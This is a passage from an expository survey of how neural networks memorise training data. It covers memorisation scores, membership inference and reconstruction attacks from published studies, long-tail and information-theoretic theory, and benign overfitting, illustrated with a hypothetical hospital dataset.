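| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

At either tolerance, more images had steadily rising scores than steadily falling ones. Even if images whose scores rose and then fell are also counted as memorised less, that group makes up 46% or 29% of the total, depending on the tolerance. The tolerance matters because each image was missing from only about 120 of the 400 networks, so a change of 0.05 could easily be noise.

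The images with rising scores were often ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a picture labelled "sunflower" that also shows a bee. A better network is more likely to give such an image a different, reasonable label if it hasn't trained on it, and will still fit the official label if it has, and both effects raise the score. For the hospital, a larger network would therefore probably rely less on typical patients' own records to predict their outcomes, and more on the records of patients whose outcomes look wrong.

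Lukasik and colleagues also tested distillation, which trains a small network to copy the outputs of a large one instead of the original labels. It lowered the small network's memorisation and raised its accuracy on new images. In one comparison, 97% of the images whose memorisation scores fell were ones that larger networks memorise more. Distillation therefore seems to reduce mainly the least helpful memorisation, but this is little evidence about whether a network could do without memorising rare but correctly labelled examples.

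### From memorised labels to exposed records

The membership attack whose advantage equals the memorisation score checks only whether the network predicts the right label. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) built a stronger attack, the likelihood-ratio attack, which uses the network's confidence.

The attacker needs data similar to the training data, and uses it to train a few hundred "shadow" networks of the same kind as the target. Half of them train on the record in question and half don't. The attacker then records each shadow network's confidence p in the record's true label and converts it to

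φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker fits one curve to the values from networks that trained on the record and another to the values from networks that didn't. The attacker then queries the target network and calculates how much more likely its confidence is under the first curve than under the second. If this ratio is high enough, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training set.

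This is close to Feldman and Zhang's design, but it can detect records with low memorisation scores. Suppose nearly every network predicts the typical heart-failure patient's outcome correctly, so the score is 0.01. If networks are usually 90% confident when trained without the record and 99.9% confident when trained with it, φ rises from 2.2 to 6.9. When φ varies little between networks, that difference is enough to reveal that the patient's record was in the training data, so a low memorisation score doesn't show that a record is safe.

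Membership attacks work much better when they compare a record's loss on the target network with shadow networks' losses on the same record. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy, the simple attack that flags low-loss records was right 60% of the time overall. It was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, because many images are easy for any network. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, while the simple attack identified almost none. At the same false positive rate, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 1.4% of the training examples for a small language model trained on Wikipedia text. It worked equally well when the shadow networks shared no training images with the target, but was weaker when their images came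 from a different source.

To find out which records are most exposed, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images at a time to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and measured how far apart the two bell curves were for each one. The curves nearly coincided for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They were further apart for correctly labelled ImageNet images of the same classes, further still for CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and furthest for CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Because the researchers chose which images to add, this is fairly direct evidence that being an outlier causes exposure.

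Average overfitting is a poor guide to this kind of leakage. Networks with larger generalisation gaps were generally more exposed, but Carlini and colleagues found that exposure could differ by a factor of 100 between networks with identical gaps.

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, looked for the training images most exposed to membership inference. The images that their attack flagged mostly lay at the edge of their class in the network's internal representation, such as a cat behind a red net or a tiny bird in a large sky. This fits the other evidence but adds less than it seems to. The network was 99.85% accurate on its training images and 91.78% on new ones, a sizeable gap for a network they describe as not overfitted. Their attack also used only the loss, and attacks of that kind failed to identify members confidently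 in Carlini and colleagues' test, so some of the flagged images may not be especially exposed.

### Removing the most exposed records

If a few outliers account for most of the leakage, the hospital could delete those patients' records and train again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of the data to measure how often the likelihood-ratio attack succeeded on each image. Then they deleted the 5,000 images on which it succeeded most often, trained new networks on the remaining 45,000, and attacked those images.

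At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack had originally identified 1.5% of all the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were kept. Deleting the worst outliers would have cut leakage by a factor of 15 if the remaining images had stayed as safe as before. Instead, some images that had been safe became exposed, and the attack now identified 0.6% of the remaining 45,000.

Competition for space in the network doesn't seem to explain why deleting 5,000 memorised images leads it to memorise others. When the researchers replaced the deleted images with 5,000 CIFAR-100 images that had random labels, the network had plenty of new outliers to store, yet the remaining CIFAR-10 images were about as exposed as they were without the replacements. This result is plausible for networks that can fit 50,000 random labels.

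Further experiments ruled out several other explanations. Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack as successful as before, so the smaller dataset wasn't responsible. Two separate sets of 100,000 networks gave scores with a correlation of 0.9998, so measurement noise was negligible. The effect also persisted after 5,275 duplicates were removed.

The loss of similar images does seem to matter. The researchers took ten images that had become much more exposed, with the attacker's average advantage rising from 0.42 to 0.80. For each one, they deleted from the full dataset only the 25 images whose absence most helped the attack. That alone raised the advantage by 0.22, more than half the original effect. Doing the same for ten random images raised it by only 0.08.

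Suppose three of the hospital's patients have the same rare disorder. While all three are in the training data, each makes the other two look less unusual. If one of them asks the hospital to delete their record, the other two become easier to identify, even though their own records have not changed.

### Cost, datasets and training recipes

These experiments take a lot of computation. Each of Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet networks needed about 50 hours on eight graphics processors, so 2,000 of them took roughly 800,000 processor-hours. The onion experiment needed only about 1,000 processor-hours, because each network trained in 16 seconds. The hospital's problem is closer to the onion experiment. If a network for 4,000 records trains in a minute, training 2,000 would take one machine a day and a half. For a large language model, even a few hundred training runs are infeasible.

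Some substitutes for the memorisation score take less computation but can be misleading. One is the average probability that a network assigns to an example's correct label during training. It correlates well with the memorisation score, but Lukasik and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the split into scores near 0 and near 1 as networks grew.

The evidence also comes mostly from small, public image datasets with one label per picture. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain many near-duplicates. None of the image datasets is structured like medical records, where a patient may appear several times and outcomes depend partly on chance.

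The results also depend on how the network was trained. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) repeated the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10 with three training recipes. With a recipe like the original one, the attack identified 10.3% of training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With stronger regularisation it identified 2.7%, and with a network also pretrained on ImageNet, 0.5%. Test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and then 97.0%. The first network's average loss was 71 times as high on new images as on training images, so the early results partly reflect networks that were extremely overconfident about their training data.

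They also checked whether the attack flags the same images each time. They ran the experiment 12 times, changing only the random seed, and flagged images at a very strict threshold. In any two runs, the images flagged in both made up about half of the images flagged in either. Across all 12 runs, the attack flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 of them (7.6%) every time. The ranking of images from safest to most exposed was much more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs.

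The near-perfect agreement in the onion experiment came from averaging over 100,000 networks. Such an average shows which patients a training recipe tends to expose, but the hospital would release only one network. That network would expose some patients by chance, and an audit of other networks trained the same way could miss them.

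## Theory: when accurate learning requires memorisation

Deleting records and retraining shows what a particular training procedure memorises. It can't rule out that another algorithm would be as accurate without memorising anything. A proof can cover every algorithm, but it requires a precise description of the data. The theorems below differ mainly in that description and in their definition of memorisation.

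### The long-tail argument

Feldman's theory, whose predictions Feldman and Zhang later tested by deleting memorised images, treats data as a mixture of many types. Photographs of birds include many species, each close up, in foliage or against the sky. The hospital's patients include many with ordinary heart failure, a few with heart failure and a kidney transplant, and the 34-year-old with the metabolic disorder. The argument has six steps:

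1. A few types are common and very many are rare. The rare ones form the long tail, which makes up a sizeable share of all cases.
2. The training algorithm has no list of how frequent each type is. It has only its n examples.
3. For many types, the algorithm can't predict the right label until it has an example of that type, because the other types give little guidance.
4. Some types appear exactly once among the n examples. A few of these singletons come from types with a frequency near 1/n, so about one future case in n will resemble them. Others are outliers, from types so rare that the model will probably never meet another.
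5. Memorising the label of a singleton helps with future cases if its type has a frequency near 1/n, and is useless if it is an outlier.
6. A single example gives no clue as to which it is. An algorithm that refuses to memorise the labels of outliers will therefore also miss useful examples.

A hospital might see one patient with a metabolic disorder among 4,000 if the disorder affected one patient in 4,000, or if it affected one in a million and this patient happened to turn up.

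Feldman gives an artificial case where an algorithm loses much accuracy if it can't tell which types of example are frequent. Half of all cases come from n/2 types that each have frequency 1/n, and the other half from n²/2 types that each have frequency 1/n². Each type has one of two labels, chosen by coin toss. An algorithm with a list of the frequent types could ignore the others and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. An algorithm that lacks the list and gets half of its training examples wrong loses more than 13 percentage points.

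### What each unfitted example costs

To make the argument exact, Feldman supposes that each type's frequency comes at random from a list of possible frequencies, which are then rescaled to add up to 1. The labels come from a separate random process. Let err(A) be the expected error of algorithm A on new cases, and let opt be the lowest expected error that any algorithm can achieve with n examples. Then

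err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that A's model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen type. The coefficient τ₁ is the average frequency of the types that appear exactly once. A type with frequency α has a probability of nα(1 − α)^(n−1) of appearing once, and the formula averages α using these probabilities as weights.

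The proof relies on labels and frequencies being independent, so the only evidence about a type's frequency is the number of times it appears. If the model gets a singleton wrong, it will also be wrong on every future case of that type, and these make up a fraction τ₁ of all cases on average. The best algorithm avoids these errors by fitting every example, so each unfitted singleton adds τ₁ to the gap between A and the best. The inequality above leaves out types that appear twice or more, which have similar coefficients.

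Feldman's numerical example uses Zipf's law, under which the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples:

- About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are singletons.
- τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so each unfitted singleton causes about one extra error per 106,000 new cases.
- With ten equally common classes, a model that hasn't memorised the singletons guesses one in ten correctly and gets about 7,650 wrong.
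- The extra error is 7,650 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points.

The best possible algorithm has an error of about 15%, because about 17% of new cases belong to types that are missing from the training data. An algorithm that memorises no singletons has an error of about 22%. Roughly 70% of the singletons come from types rarer than one in 100,000, but memorising them provides only about a third of the gain in accuracy. An algorithm that could recognise these singletons could therefore keep most of the gain without memorising them.

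If the other examples leave a 90% chance of error on a singleton, the model can fit it reliably only with a memorisation score near 0.9. Feldman used this to calculate the cost of forbidding any score above 0.5, with ten classes and Zipf frequencies:

| Types | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
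| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the first two rows describe two groups of patients at one hospital, and the smaller group is a sixth of the total, the same limit on memorisation reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. Differential privacy that protects only the labels, with ε of about 1.8, gives the same calculated losses. The section on interventions covers the measured loss of accuracy from private training.

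### What the long-tail theorem assumes

The loss in accuracy from ignoring singletons depends on some types having a frequency near 1/n. If every rare type had a frequency below 1/(2n²), an algorithm could ignore all the singletons and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. Feldman points to datasets in which counts of objects or fine-grained categories have long tails. However, the types in the theory need not match any category people would name, because they depend on how the algorithm represents the data. Researchers therefore cannot simply count them, which makes the deletion experiments more important as evidence.

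The labels of rare types must also be hard to predict from other types. If the algorithm can find one simple rule that covers both the 34-year-old and the heart-failure patients, it does not need to memorise anything. The theorem still applies if such a rule exists but no feasible algorithm can find it.

The result largely holds even when some labels are wrong. If a clerk may have mistyped the outcome of the only patient with some disorder, the recorded outcome is still the best guess, because clerks are usually right. If there are two possible outcomes and the record is right 95% of the time, not fitting it raises the expected error by 0.90 × τ₁. But if the clerk mistyped the outcome of a heart-failure patient, hundreds of similar records indicate the correct one, so memorising the mistake is unnecessary and can do harm.

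The most delicate assumption concerns real-valued data, where exactly the same record almost never occurs twice. If an accurate model is changed to give wrong answers on its exact training records and nowhere else, it fits none of its training data but is just as accurate on new cases. Accuracy therefore doesn't require fitting in itself. To link the two, Feldman assumes that a model's prediction on one example is tied to its predictions on others of the same type, and calls this coupling. The error added by each unfitted singleton is then proportional to the strength of the coupling.

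Coupling holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers when the types are well separated, and Feldman proved it for certain linear classifiers on data with many features. The argument that it also holds for neural networks is based on their resemblance to these two kinds of classifier. The deletion experiments give this argument some support, since removing one memorised image often made a network fail on a similar test image.

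The theorem seems to conflict with Arpit and colleagues' finding that regularisation can hinder the fitting of random labels without hurting accuracy on real images. Feldman replies that nearly all of their regularised networks still fitted the true labels almost perfectly, although their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they must have memorised many true labels. Only two of the regularisers left some true labels unfitted, with training accuracy of about 97%, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy. Feldman's reading of the experiment is reasonable, but it shows only that the results are compatible with the theory.

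### When the content has to stay too

A memorised label takes up only a few bits, but Brown and colleagues constructed two simple problems where an accurate algorithm must also retain the content of its training examples.

One task is an abstraction of language modelling. Each type has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example gives the name of the type, a copy of the string that breaks off at a random point, and the next bit. At test time the model receives a copy that breaks off at another point and must predict the next bit. Suppose the hospital's transplant unit uses a standard discharge letter and the network has trained on the first half of one copy. A later letter could break off anywhere in that half, so the network needs every word of it, although it has to predict only one word in each test.

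For a single example and no noise, Brown and colleagues proved that an algorithm whose error is within ε of the best possible must retain at least

(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε)) bits

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 430 bits, and the average example contains only about 500.

The other problem is an abstraction of image labelling. Each type fixes the values of a few features, and the rest are random, with either value equally likely. Suppose the hospital records 10,000 yes-or-no findings for each patient, and a rare disorder fixes 400 of them. Two patients with the disorder agree on about 5,200 findings, made up of those 400 and about half of the other 9,600. Two unrelated patients agree on about 5,000, give or take 50, so storing one patient with the disorder is enough to recognise the next.

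But with only one patient on file, nobody can tell which 400 findings matter. If the network kept 1,000 findings at random, it would average 520 matches for a patient with the disorder and 500 for anyone else, give or take 16. That difference is too small to be reliable. To recognise the disorder, the network has to keep thousands of irrelevant findings.

Brown and colleagues' main theorem covers many types at once. For every algorithm with close to the best possible accuracy,

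I(X; M | P) ≥ c × n × d

where X is the training set, M is the model, P is a complete description of how the data arise, and c is a constant. The left side is how much the model would reveal about the training records to someone who already had P. The whole training set contains about nd bits, so the model must retain a constant fraction of it, and that fraction is specific to these patients. For the string problem they proved something stronger: as accuracy approaches the best possible, the model must retain almost everything about a large share of the examples.

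The theorem does not show that an attacker could recover this information in a reasonable time. Brown and colleagues tested that separately on synthetic data for the labelling problem, and their attack recovered over 97% of the bits of the singletons on average.

The result assumes that the types are independent, so examples of one type don't help an algorithm learn about another. That is a strong assumption for hospital data. A network might learn from common diseases that potassium levels matter and room numbers don't, and then it wouldn't need to keep the 34-year-old's room number. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of the theorem to hold without it, as long as the algorithm can't fully separate relevant details from irrelevant ones. An algorithm given P at the start wouldn't need to memorise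 anything, so prior knowledge about a population can substitute for memorising its members.

### How more examples reduce the need to memorise

With as many equally common types as training examples, about 37% of the examples are singletons. If the sample grows only moderately, from k examples of k types to k log k, the singletons almost disappear and Brown and colleagues' theorem no longer gives a useful bound. Feldman and colleagues extended the approach to types with several examples. As a formula, their measure of data memorisation, which they call excess memorisation, is

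I(model; training set | θ) = I(model; training set) − I(model; θ)

where θ is the unknown pattern that defines a type.

In the simplest problem, each patient is a list of d measurements that follow a bell curve centred on zero. Among patients with a certain disorder, every measurement has correlation λ with the pattern θ. The algorithm receives the measurements of n patients with the disorder and must then distinguish new patients who have it from those who don't.

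The lower bound comes from a strong data-processing inequality, a standard tool in information theory. The model's only source of information about a new patient is the training patients, and they resemble the new patient only weakly, through the disorder. So of all the information the model retains about the training patients, at most a small fraction ρ can be information about the new one. Accurate classification needs some amount C of information about the new patient, and the model must therefore retain at least C/ρ bits about the training patients. A second inequality of the same kind shows that at most a fraction s of what it retains can be about θ. This leaves

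excess memorisation ≥ (1 − s) × C / ρ

C = (1 − 2a) log₂((1 − a)/a)

for an algorithm with an error of at most a.

Take d = 10,000 measurements, λ = 0.2, an error of at most 10%, and a single training patient:

- ρ is λ⁴ = 0.0016, so each bit the model retains carries at most 0.0016 bits about a new patient.
- C is 0.8 × log₂ 9, or about 2.54 bits. This can be more than one bit for a yes-or-no question because it measures how strongly the model must correlate with the new patient's measurements, not the length of the answer.
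- C/ρ is about 1,585 bits.
- s is λ² = 0.04, which leaves at least 1,520 bits of excess memorisation.

With n training patients, the bound becomes 1,520/n bits, so ten patients reduce it to 152 bits. In general, if λ is just large enough for the algorithm to learn from one example, 1/λ⁴ is proportional to d, so the bound is proportional to d/n.

More patients help because averaging their measurements cancels out some of the random variation between individuals. With one patient on file, comparing a new patient on all 10,000 measurements gives an error of about 2%, and comparing on only 1,000 gives about 26%. With the average of ten patients, comparing on 1,000 measurements gives about 4%, so the algorithm can discard nine tenths of the measurements. Feldman and colleagues showed that a simple algorithm of this kind comes within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound, as long as n is below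 a small multiple of √d. In that range, collecting more examples is essentially the only way to memorise less without losing accuracy.

How quickly the requirement falls depends on the problem. In Brown and colleagues' labelling problem it falls as d/4ⁿ, because any finding on which two patients with the disorder differ must be irrelevant, so the algorithm can discard it. For a yes-or-no version of the bell-curve problem, Feldman and colleagues found that the requirement falls as d/n up to about √d examples and is close to zero beyond √d log d. The hospital can't work out the requirement for its own data without knowing which problem its data resemble.

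When the data contain many types, the memorisation required for each type adds up. With 1,000 equally common types and 7,000 examples, only about six types would appear exactly once, so a bound based on these singletons would require almost no memorisation. But in the bell-curve problem, each type still requires about a seventh as much excess memorisation as it would with one example. Feldman and colleagues suggest that language models face many such problems, because their internal representations group similar texts into clusters and many clusters are rare. This analogy is plausible but goes beyond what they proved.

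### Tracing training records in convex problems

Other researchers define memorisation by whether someone can identify the training records. They study stochastic convex optimisation, in which an algorithm chooses d parameters within a bounded region to minimise the average loss on future data, where the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters. Convex problems are simple enough to allow exact proofs, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

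*On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) defines a tracer as a membership inference attack that has access to the trained parameters. An algorithm is traceable on m records if some tracer correctly flags m of the n training records on average, with a false positive rate of at most some small ξ.

A simple case shows why accurate parameters can reveal whose records a model was trained on. Suppose the model is just the average of 100 patients' records, each with 10,000 measurements that are +1 or −1 at random. The tracer multiplies a record by the average, measurement by measurement, and takes the mean of the products. For a training patient the result is about 0.01, because that patient's record makes up a hundredth of the average. For anyone else it is about 0, give or take 0.001. With only 100 measurements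 per patient, the chance variation would also be about 0.01, and the tracer could hardly tell training patients from other people.

In 2024 Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues proved a result about one convex problem. For every sufficiently accurate algorithm that uses close to the minimum number of examples, there is some distribution of data on which a tracer has at least a one-in-three chance of identifying a constant fraction of the training set. The published proof requires the number of parameters to grow faster than the fourth power of the number of examples.

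Voitovych and colleagues extended the result to other ways of measuring the size of the parameters and found the point at which tracing becomes unavoidable. They compared the lowest excess error that any algorithm can guarantee with the lowest that a differentially private algorithm can guarantee. For Euclidean length, with n records and d parameters, these are 1/√n and 1/√n + √d/(εn), up to constants and logarithms. With 10,000 records, a million parameters and ε = 1, the formulas give about 0.01 and 0.11.

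At an excess error of 0.11 or more, there is a private algorithm from which no tracer can reliably identify even one record. At excess errors somewhat below that, a tracer can identify on the order of 1/(excess error)² records from any algorithm. At an excess error of 0.02, that is about 2,500 of the 10,000 records. So in these problems, an algorithm that is even slightly too accurate to be private must leak more than a few records.

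The same doesn't hold for every classification problem. For example, a model might predict that a patient will return if one blood test is above some cut-off. No differentially private algorithm can learn such cut-offs in general, but Voitovych and colleagues proved that a tracer can identify only a small number of records, however large the training set. More generally, the number is at most about the VC dimension times log² n. An algorithm that isn't differentially private therefore doesn't always expose a large share of its training set.

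Traceability also differs from retaining content. In these convex problems, an algorithm can round its parameters coarsely and so retain far less information than the training set contains. Voitovych and colleagues point out that memorisation in Brown and colleagues' sense therefore doesn't arise in these problems, even though many records are traceable.

### A compressed model that resists tracing

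In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion from Attias and colleagues for the same convex problem. After training, they use a random matrix to compress the parameters into a much shorter list of numbers, make these numbers less precise, and use the same matrix to expand them back to the original size. For 4,000 examples, the short list could have about 4,100 numbers, regardless of how many parameters the original model had.

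The new model provably has nearly the same generalisation gap as the original on any data, and tracing it is provably no better than guessing. If a tracer has some probability of identifying a constant fraction of the training records, it has at least the same probability of wrongly flagging some fresh record. This holds even if the tracer has the random matrix, because the short list contains too little information about which records the algorithm trained on.

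Both theorems are correct, because the tracing theorem requires the parameters to stay within a bounded region and the compressed model doesn't meet that condition. Its parameters equal the original ones on average over the random matrices, but their average squared length is greater. The loss in this problem is linear, so doubling every parameter doubles the model's gain. The tracing theorem defines accuracy by comparison with the best model inside the region, and a model outside the region can match that one without having learnt as much.

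Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation, by which they mean a small generalisation gap. A network that predicts "no return" for every patient has a gap close to zero and memorises nobody. The theorems that require memorisation are about how error on new cases compares with the best achievable error, and a small gap is little evidence that the two are close. The construction is therefore weak evidence against Feldman's theorem, which also concerns a different kind of problem and a different kind of memorisation.

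### Bits and parameters

The long-tail theorem and the two theorems about content limit how accurate a model can be while retaining little of its training data. They hold for any learning algorithm, regardless of the number of parameters. For example, they apply to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no trained parameters.

Storing the labels takes as little capacity as it did for random labels. In the Zipf example, the labels of the 8,500 singletons would fit in about 900 parameters of 32 bits each.

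Storing the content of examples takes much more space. By Brown and colleagues' theorem, the model must occupy on the order of nd bits for n examples with d features each. For 4,000 patients with 10,000 yes-or-no findings each, that is 40 million bits, or 1.25 million 32-bit parameters, up to a constant factor. Such a model would have far more parameters than examples, but it would need all of them to be accurate. Brown's informal account of the work, *What must machine learning models memorize?*, concludes that attempts to shrink the model can't succeed for some tasks. With enough additional data, though, a much smaller model would suffice for some of these tasks, because the algorithm could then identify which findings matter.

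The tracing theorems do involve the number of parameters, and they apply only when it exceeds the number of examples. But in those problems each parameter corresponds to one measurement in the data, so adding parameters changes the task, whereas doubling the width of the hospital's network does not. None of these theorems determines whether the wider network would memorise more than the narrow one, or whether the narrow one already had all the capacity it needed.

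## Theory: how spare parameters let a network fit noise and still generalise

Storing labels takes far less capacity than storing whole records, and researchers have worked out how many parameters each requires for some kinds of network.

### Fitting the labels

Zhang and colleagues' network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples, and their proof shows how. With 4,000 patients and 50 measurements per patient, the construction works like this:

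1. Use 50 parameters to combine each patient's measurements into a single number, so that no two patients get the same number. Line the patients up in order of that number.
2. Give the network 4,000 hidden units, one per patient. Each unit outputs zero up to a threshold and rises steadily after it. Place each threshold just before the unit's own patient.
3. Set the units' output weights from left to right. The second unit outputs zero for the first patient, so its weight can correct the second prediction without disturbing the first, and so on down the line.

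This takes 50 + 4,000 + 4,000 = 8,050 parameters. For all of CIFAR-10 it takes 103,072, about a sixteenth of the number of parameters in the Inception network that fitted random labels.

Deeper networks can fit the data with fewer parameters. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, proved that about n^(2/3) parameters are enough to fit n examples, as long as no two examples are extremely close together compared with the spread of the data. By their calculation, 0.7 million parameters could fit the labels of a million ImageNet images. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the requirement to about √n, which is the theoretical minimum if logarithmic factors are ignored.

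Their network works as a lookup table. It lines up the examples as before and divides them into blocks. For each block, it stores two very long whole numbers, one encoding the examples' positions on the line and the other their labels. Later layers read off the positions one at a time until one matches the input, then output the corresponding label.

The network can have so few parameters only because each one holds so many digits. Vardi and colleagues proved that cutting the number of parameters from n to n^(1−a), for a up to 1/2, requires about n^a bits per parameter, so the total stays near n bits. A network with parameters of ordinary precision therefore can't memorise a large dataset with only about √n parameters. It could still have fewer parameters than examples, since the random CIFAR-10 labels would fit in about 5,200 parameters of 32 bits each.

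Yang and Yang (2026) found in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* that, under similar conditions, a network's width multiplied by its depth has to be about √n to memorise n examples. For 40,000 examples, ignoring constants, a network could be 100 units wide and 2 layers deep, with about 20,000 parameters, or 10 units wide and 20 layers deep, with about 2,000.

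These results cover the worst case, where the labels are arbitrary. Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, instead asked how large a network has to be to fit one particular dataset with two classes. They studied convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, whose output stays the same when the image shifts. The required size depends on how many balls it takes to cover each class without coming too close to the other, counting an image and its shifted copies as one. If scans of healthy and ill patients form two well-separated clusters, adding more scans to each doesn't require a larger network. With random labels the two classes are thoroughly mixed, so nearly every image needs its own ball and the advantage disappears.

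In all these proofs the researchers set the parameters by hand or with a special algorithm, and gradient descent may never find such compact solutions. In Attri and Guth's experiments, the number of parameters needed to fit random labels grew roughly as n^0.8.

### Storing the examples themselves

Reconstructing the training inputs from the parameters takes far more capacity. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2026) studies a random-features model, a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, so training sets only the p output weights. Unlike the convex problems in the previous section, this model can gain parameters while the data stay the same.

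The model was trained on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks, each made up of 3,072 numbers. The training error reached zero at about 100 parameters, but the error in reconstructing the photographs fell only at around 100 × 3,072 = 307,200 parameters. With ten times that many, the reconstructions looked almost identical to the originals.

A network needs about n parameters to fit n labels, because each label gives one equation to satisfy. An attacker who wants to reconstruct the n training examples from the trained weights needs the network to have about d × n parameters, because each example contains d unknown numbers and each parameter supplies one equation. The trained weights are a weighted sum of the hidden-layer outputs for the training examples, so the attacker searches for n inputs whose hidden-layer outputs can be combined to give the same weights. If the network has too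 few parameters, many incorrect sets of inputs also meet this condition.

| Training data | Numbers per example (d) | Parameters to fit the labels (about n) | Parameters to reconstruct the data (about d × n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 100 | 307,200 |
| All of CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 154 million |
| ImageNet at 299 × 299 pixels | 268,203 | 1.28 million | 344 billion |
| The hospital's records | 50 | 4,000 | 200,000 |

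Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had 33 times as many parameters as CIFAR-10 has images, but only about a hundredth of the number in the last column. It could memorise every label but had too few parameters to store the photographs. The hospital is in a worse position because its records are so short that even a modest network would exceed the second threshold.

The proof is narrower than the experiments. It covers only datasets where n is at most proportional to d, which excludes the hospital's, and it assumes that the attacker knows every combination of the training examples' hidden-layer outputs, not just the one stored in the weights. Iurada and colleagues proved only for two examples that the attack recovers both rather than finding one twice. In the experiments, the attack worked with the weights alone, including on synthetic data with 100 examples of 30 numbers each.

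The attack also worked on ordinary two-layer networks and on deep residual networks (which add shortcuts between layers) when the last layer alone had more than about d × n parameters. Those tests used as few as ten images. The attacker also knew the last layer's starting values, which a hospital would have no reason to publish.

Iurada and colleagues suspect that nobody could reconstruct the whole dataset from a network between the two thresholds, because p parameters of fixed precision can't hold d × n independent numbers. But such a network could still store a few records completely, and they suggest that these may be outliers.

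### Why fitting noise can be harmless

Having room to store wrong labels doesn't explain why storing them leaves other predictions intact. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, answered this for linear models, which predict by multiplying each measurement by a coefficient and adding the results. If a model has more coefficients than examples, many settings fit the data exactly. They studied the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

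Suppose a hospital predicts a recovery score for each of 100 patients. The true score equals the severity of the illness, and the recorded score is the true score plus a random error. Severity and error each typically vary by about 1 point. The hospital also records 10,000 irrelevant measurements that each vary by only about 0.01.

If one patient's recorded score is 1 point too high, the model can fit the error by adding that patient's own 10,000 irrelevant measurements to the corresponding coefficients. This raises the patient's prediction by the sum of 10,000 squares of about 0.0001 each, which is 1 point. A new patient's prediction changes by the sum of 10,000 products of unrelated numbers, some positive and some negative, which nearly cancel and leave about 0.01. Once the model has fitted the errors of all 100 patients this way, a new patient's prediction is off by about 0.1 points, which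 adds only 1% to the unavoidable squared error.

Storing the effect of severity in the same way, patient by patient, would add about 100 to the sum of squared coefficients, whereas a single coefficient of 1 on severity adds 1. The solution with the smallest sum therefore gives severity a coefficient of about 0.99 and uses the irrelevant measurements mainly to fit the errors. The coefficients also contain a faint copy of each patient's irrelevant measurements, which matters for the leakage from linear models in the next section.

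In the general result, the strong and weak measurements become directions in the data, ordered by how much the data vary along them. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the variances and k is the number of strong directions, the extra squared error from fitting noise of variance σ² is, up to a constant factor,

σ² × (k/n + n/R), where R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

R is the effective number of weak directions. In the example k is 1, n is 100 and R is 10,000, so the extra error is σ² × (0.01 + 0.01). The first 0.01 is the usual error from estimating one coefficient from 100 noisy scores.

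### When fitting noise does harm

Small changes to the hospital's data would make the fit harmful:

- With 200 irrelevant measurements instead of 10,000, the extra error is about as large as the unavoidable error, and with 110 it is about ten times as large. This is the peak in double descent.
- If the irrelevant measurements vary by 0.1 instead of 0.01, storing the scores patient by patient becomes as cheap as using severity. The coefficient on severity falls to about one half, and the model loses half the real effect.
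- If each irrelevant measurement has half the variance of the one before, R is about 3 however many there are, and the noise has nowhere to spread out.

Bartlett and colleagues conclude that harmless overfitting in this setting requires over-parameterisation, because the unimportant directions must greatly outnumber the examples. The hospital's real dataset, with 50 measurements for each of 4,000 patients, does not meet that condition unless the network itself creates many new features. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks also assume data with many more dimensions than examples. Whether overfitting is harmless can also depend on how an exact fit is chosen and on the shape of the data's distribution, according to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026).

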